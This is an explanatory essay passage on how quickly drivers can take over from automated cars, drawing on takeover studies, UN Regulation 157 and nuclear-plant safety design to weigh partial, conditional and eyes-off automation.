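1. The car signals the demand and keeps driving.
2. If the driver does not respond, it makes the demand more insistent within four seconds, including a warning that the driver can feel.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

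At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds and another 160 metres while it brakes. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car has to issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it.

After a severe failure, however, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer to avoid it without waiting for the driver. The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to respond, so the driver may read a message but not sleep.

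This arrangement is much closer to a nuclear plant than Level 2 is, because the machine provides the fast response and the human gets time to prepare. Ten seconds is still a fraction of the shortest time in the US nuclear standard, and whether it is enough depends on what drivers can do in that time.

### How quickly drivers take over

In 2019 Zhang and co-workers combined results from 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, most of them done in simulators. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to intervene after a request, or after the start of the event that required action, but the averages in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

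Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing a task that took their eyes off the road. Conditions with slower average times also had more variation between drivers, so a designer who plans for the average would give the slowest drivers too little time.

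Some drivers take a long time to resume control because they have no need to hurry. In Eriksson and Stanton's 2017 simulator study, drivers faced no emergency and took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A driver who finishes a sentence before taking the wheel may have been able to respond much sooner. The range is still useful for planning, because designers cannot assume that a driver will recognise an urgent request as urgent.

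Drivers also need time to regain full control after they take the wheel. In 2018 Vogelpohl and co-workers reported that about 90 percent of heavily distracted drivers had switched off the automation within 7 or 8 seconds, but that drivers took about 12 to 15 seconds to first look at the mirror and the speedometer. In Merat's simulator experiment, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

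| Stage | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| First intervention | About 2.7 seconds on average |
| Automation off, after heavy distraction | 7 to 8 seconds for most drivers |
| First look at the mirror and speedometer | 12 to 15 seconds |
| Stable steering | 35 to 40 seconds |

These figures come from different experiments, so they do not describe one driver's progress. Together they suggest that most drivers can take the wheel within ten seconds, but many need longer to understand the traffic around them. Once they steer or brake, the car can hand over control, leaving them to drive unaided.

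In 2013, Gold and co-workers compared takeover requests that came five and seven seconds before a hazard. Drivers given five seconds decided faster, but their responses were generally of lower quality. However, when Weaver and DeLucia combined 51 experiments in 2022, they found only weak evidence that shorter warnings impaired takeovers. They found stronger evidence that other tasks did, especially tasks such as reading that compete with driving for the same abilities. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover did not reliably help, which is a further reason to doubt that displays can make up for a lack of time.

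### Ninety metres and half an hour

At 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, a driver who needs three seconds to respond covers 90 metres before responding. In thirty minutes, which is 600 times as long, the car would travel 54 kilometres.

A carmaker could not give a driver 30 minutes' notice of a broken-down lorry, because the lorry may not have been there 30 minutes earlier. The analogy with nuclear plants would fail if it required equally long grace periods.

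A car does not have to manage without a human for as long as a reactor does. Inserting the control rods stops a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel needs cooling for days afterwards. A car moving at 30 metres a second can brake gently to a stop in 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres, and then it has no comparable heat to remove. If it can reach a safe place and stop without help, the driver can take as long as necessary to take over. Cars should therefore copy nuclear plants' ability to reach a safe state without a human, and they may be able to do so in seconds.

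Automatic emergency braking already gives many cars some fast protection. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking had about half as many rear-end collisions as similar cars without them. This finding weakens the claim that a Level 2 driver has no automatic backup.

Emergency braking still falls far short of a nuclear protection system. A system that prevents half of the crashes of one type leaves the other half to the driver, and emergency braking does little about a car that steers out of its lane. A reactor's protection system uses several independent channels, so that one failed sensor should not disable it. In some cars, the emergency braking may share a camera with the driving automation. If glare hides an obstacle from that camera, both can fail at once, leaving the driver to notice the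 obstacle unaided.

Stopping can also be dangerous. Suppose a car stops in a motorway lane and another driver approaches at 30 metres a second, takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The second car needs 135 metres to stop. Beyond a bend or in fog, the driver may not see the stopped car from that far away. Moving to the hard shoulder reduces the risk, but the car then has to change lanes while something is already wrong.

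Even pulling over can do harm if the system assesses the situation wrongly. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. It was following its routine for reaching a safe position and had not detected that she was underneath.

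A stopped car is therefore a weaker safe state than a cooled reactor. But it is usually much better than a moving car that nobody is controlling, and engineers can make stopping safer with better sensing and safer places to stop. A Level 2 system that relies on an inattentive driver to respond within two seconds can't be improved in the same way, because people's reactions will not get much faster.

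### The case for skipping partial automation

These time limits strengthen the proposal by Banks and co-workers to remove the supervisory role, so that a person is either driving or not. On this view, the danger comes from asking someone to do nothing for an hour and then respond like an alert driver.

When Waymo was still part of Google, it let employees use an automated highway-driving system on their commutes. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that cameras had recorded them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 mph. The company stopped developing the system and worked instead on cars that would not need a driver to take over.

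Carmakers can avoid giving drivers the role of supervising automation and still use automation before cars can drive themselves. Toyota has described a system called Guardian, in which the person drives and the machine intervenes to prevent a crash. This is much closer to the division of work in a reactor, where the operator works within limits that the protection system enforces. The driver stays engaged because they still have to steer and brake.

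Defenders of partial automation reply that it can prevent crashes while better systems are being developed. Some drivers will text or doze whether the car helps them or not, and a distracted driver may be safer in a car that stays in its lane. Partial automation should therefore be compared with the way people actually drive, not with a driver who is always alert.

That reply could be right, and a simple condition shows what it depends on. Suppose partial automation prevents b crashes per million kilometres, beyond those that emergency braking already prevents. If it makes f dangerous errors over the same distance and drivers fail to correct a share m of them, it reduces crashes only if

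f × m < b

This assumes that every uncorrected error causes a crash. If the system makes two dangerous errors and prevents 0.1 crashes per million kilometres, drivers would have to correct more than 95 percent of the errors for it to prevent more crashes than it causes. In Volvo's test-track experiment, 28 percent of drivers hit the obstacle, though an unexpected obstacle on a track may be harder to handle than a typical error on the road.

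Nobody has published reliable values of b, f and m for the systems on sale. The insurance institute found no clear reduction in crashes, which suggests that b is small or that missed errors cancel it out. Comfort is a benefit, but it is a weak reason to impose extra risk on other people.

Banks and co-workers' argument also counts against conditional (Level 3) automation, though less strongly. The driver is free to stop driving but may have to start again within ten seconds. Driving and not driving are completely separate only if the car can finish the journey or stop safely by itself.

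### Eyes-off cars in late 2026

Carmakers commonly call systems that let the driver look away "eyes-off". In October 2026 KSAT published an Associated Press report that no passenger cars with such systems were in production and companies had discontinued earlier, limited rollouts. Honda leased about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan starting in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022, at first for traffic moving at up to 60 km/h.

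The report focuses on the United States, and its statement may be too broad for China. In December 2025, China issued permits for two Level 3 models, initially for limited operation in set areas. Robotaxis, which need no driver, already carry paying passengers in some cities.

General Motors plans to launch its eyes-off system in 2028 on the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. Sam Abuelsamid, a market researcher at Telemetry, told the Associated Press that a group of companies was aiming for about the same year, with systems that work at highway speeds on more kinds of road. He expects customers to pay more for a system that frees up their time than for one they have to watch, which gives the companies a commercial reason to hurry.

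General Motors says drivers will be able to watch a film or work on a laptop. Both are visual tasks of the kind that slowed takeovers in the experiments. The company is studying takeovers in a simulator, where it has volunteers play the mobile game Candy Crush and then calls them back to driving. It measures their eye movements, heart rate and how many seconds they need to take full control. A researcher there said the company wants to alert drivers early enough, but doesn't want them to take over when the car can cope.

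A test of how quickly drivers respond to a request to take over will be most useful if it covers slow drivers as well as average ones and keeps measuring until the steering is stable. But volunteers who know they are in a test will probably respond faster than an owner who has watched films on the same commute for a year without a request.

The ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 does not apply in the United States. Abuelsamid said that little real regulation governs American systems and that carmakers are seeking approval state by state. It was therefore still unclear where General Motors would be able to offer its system in 2028.
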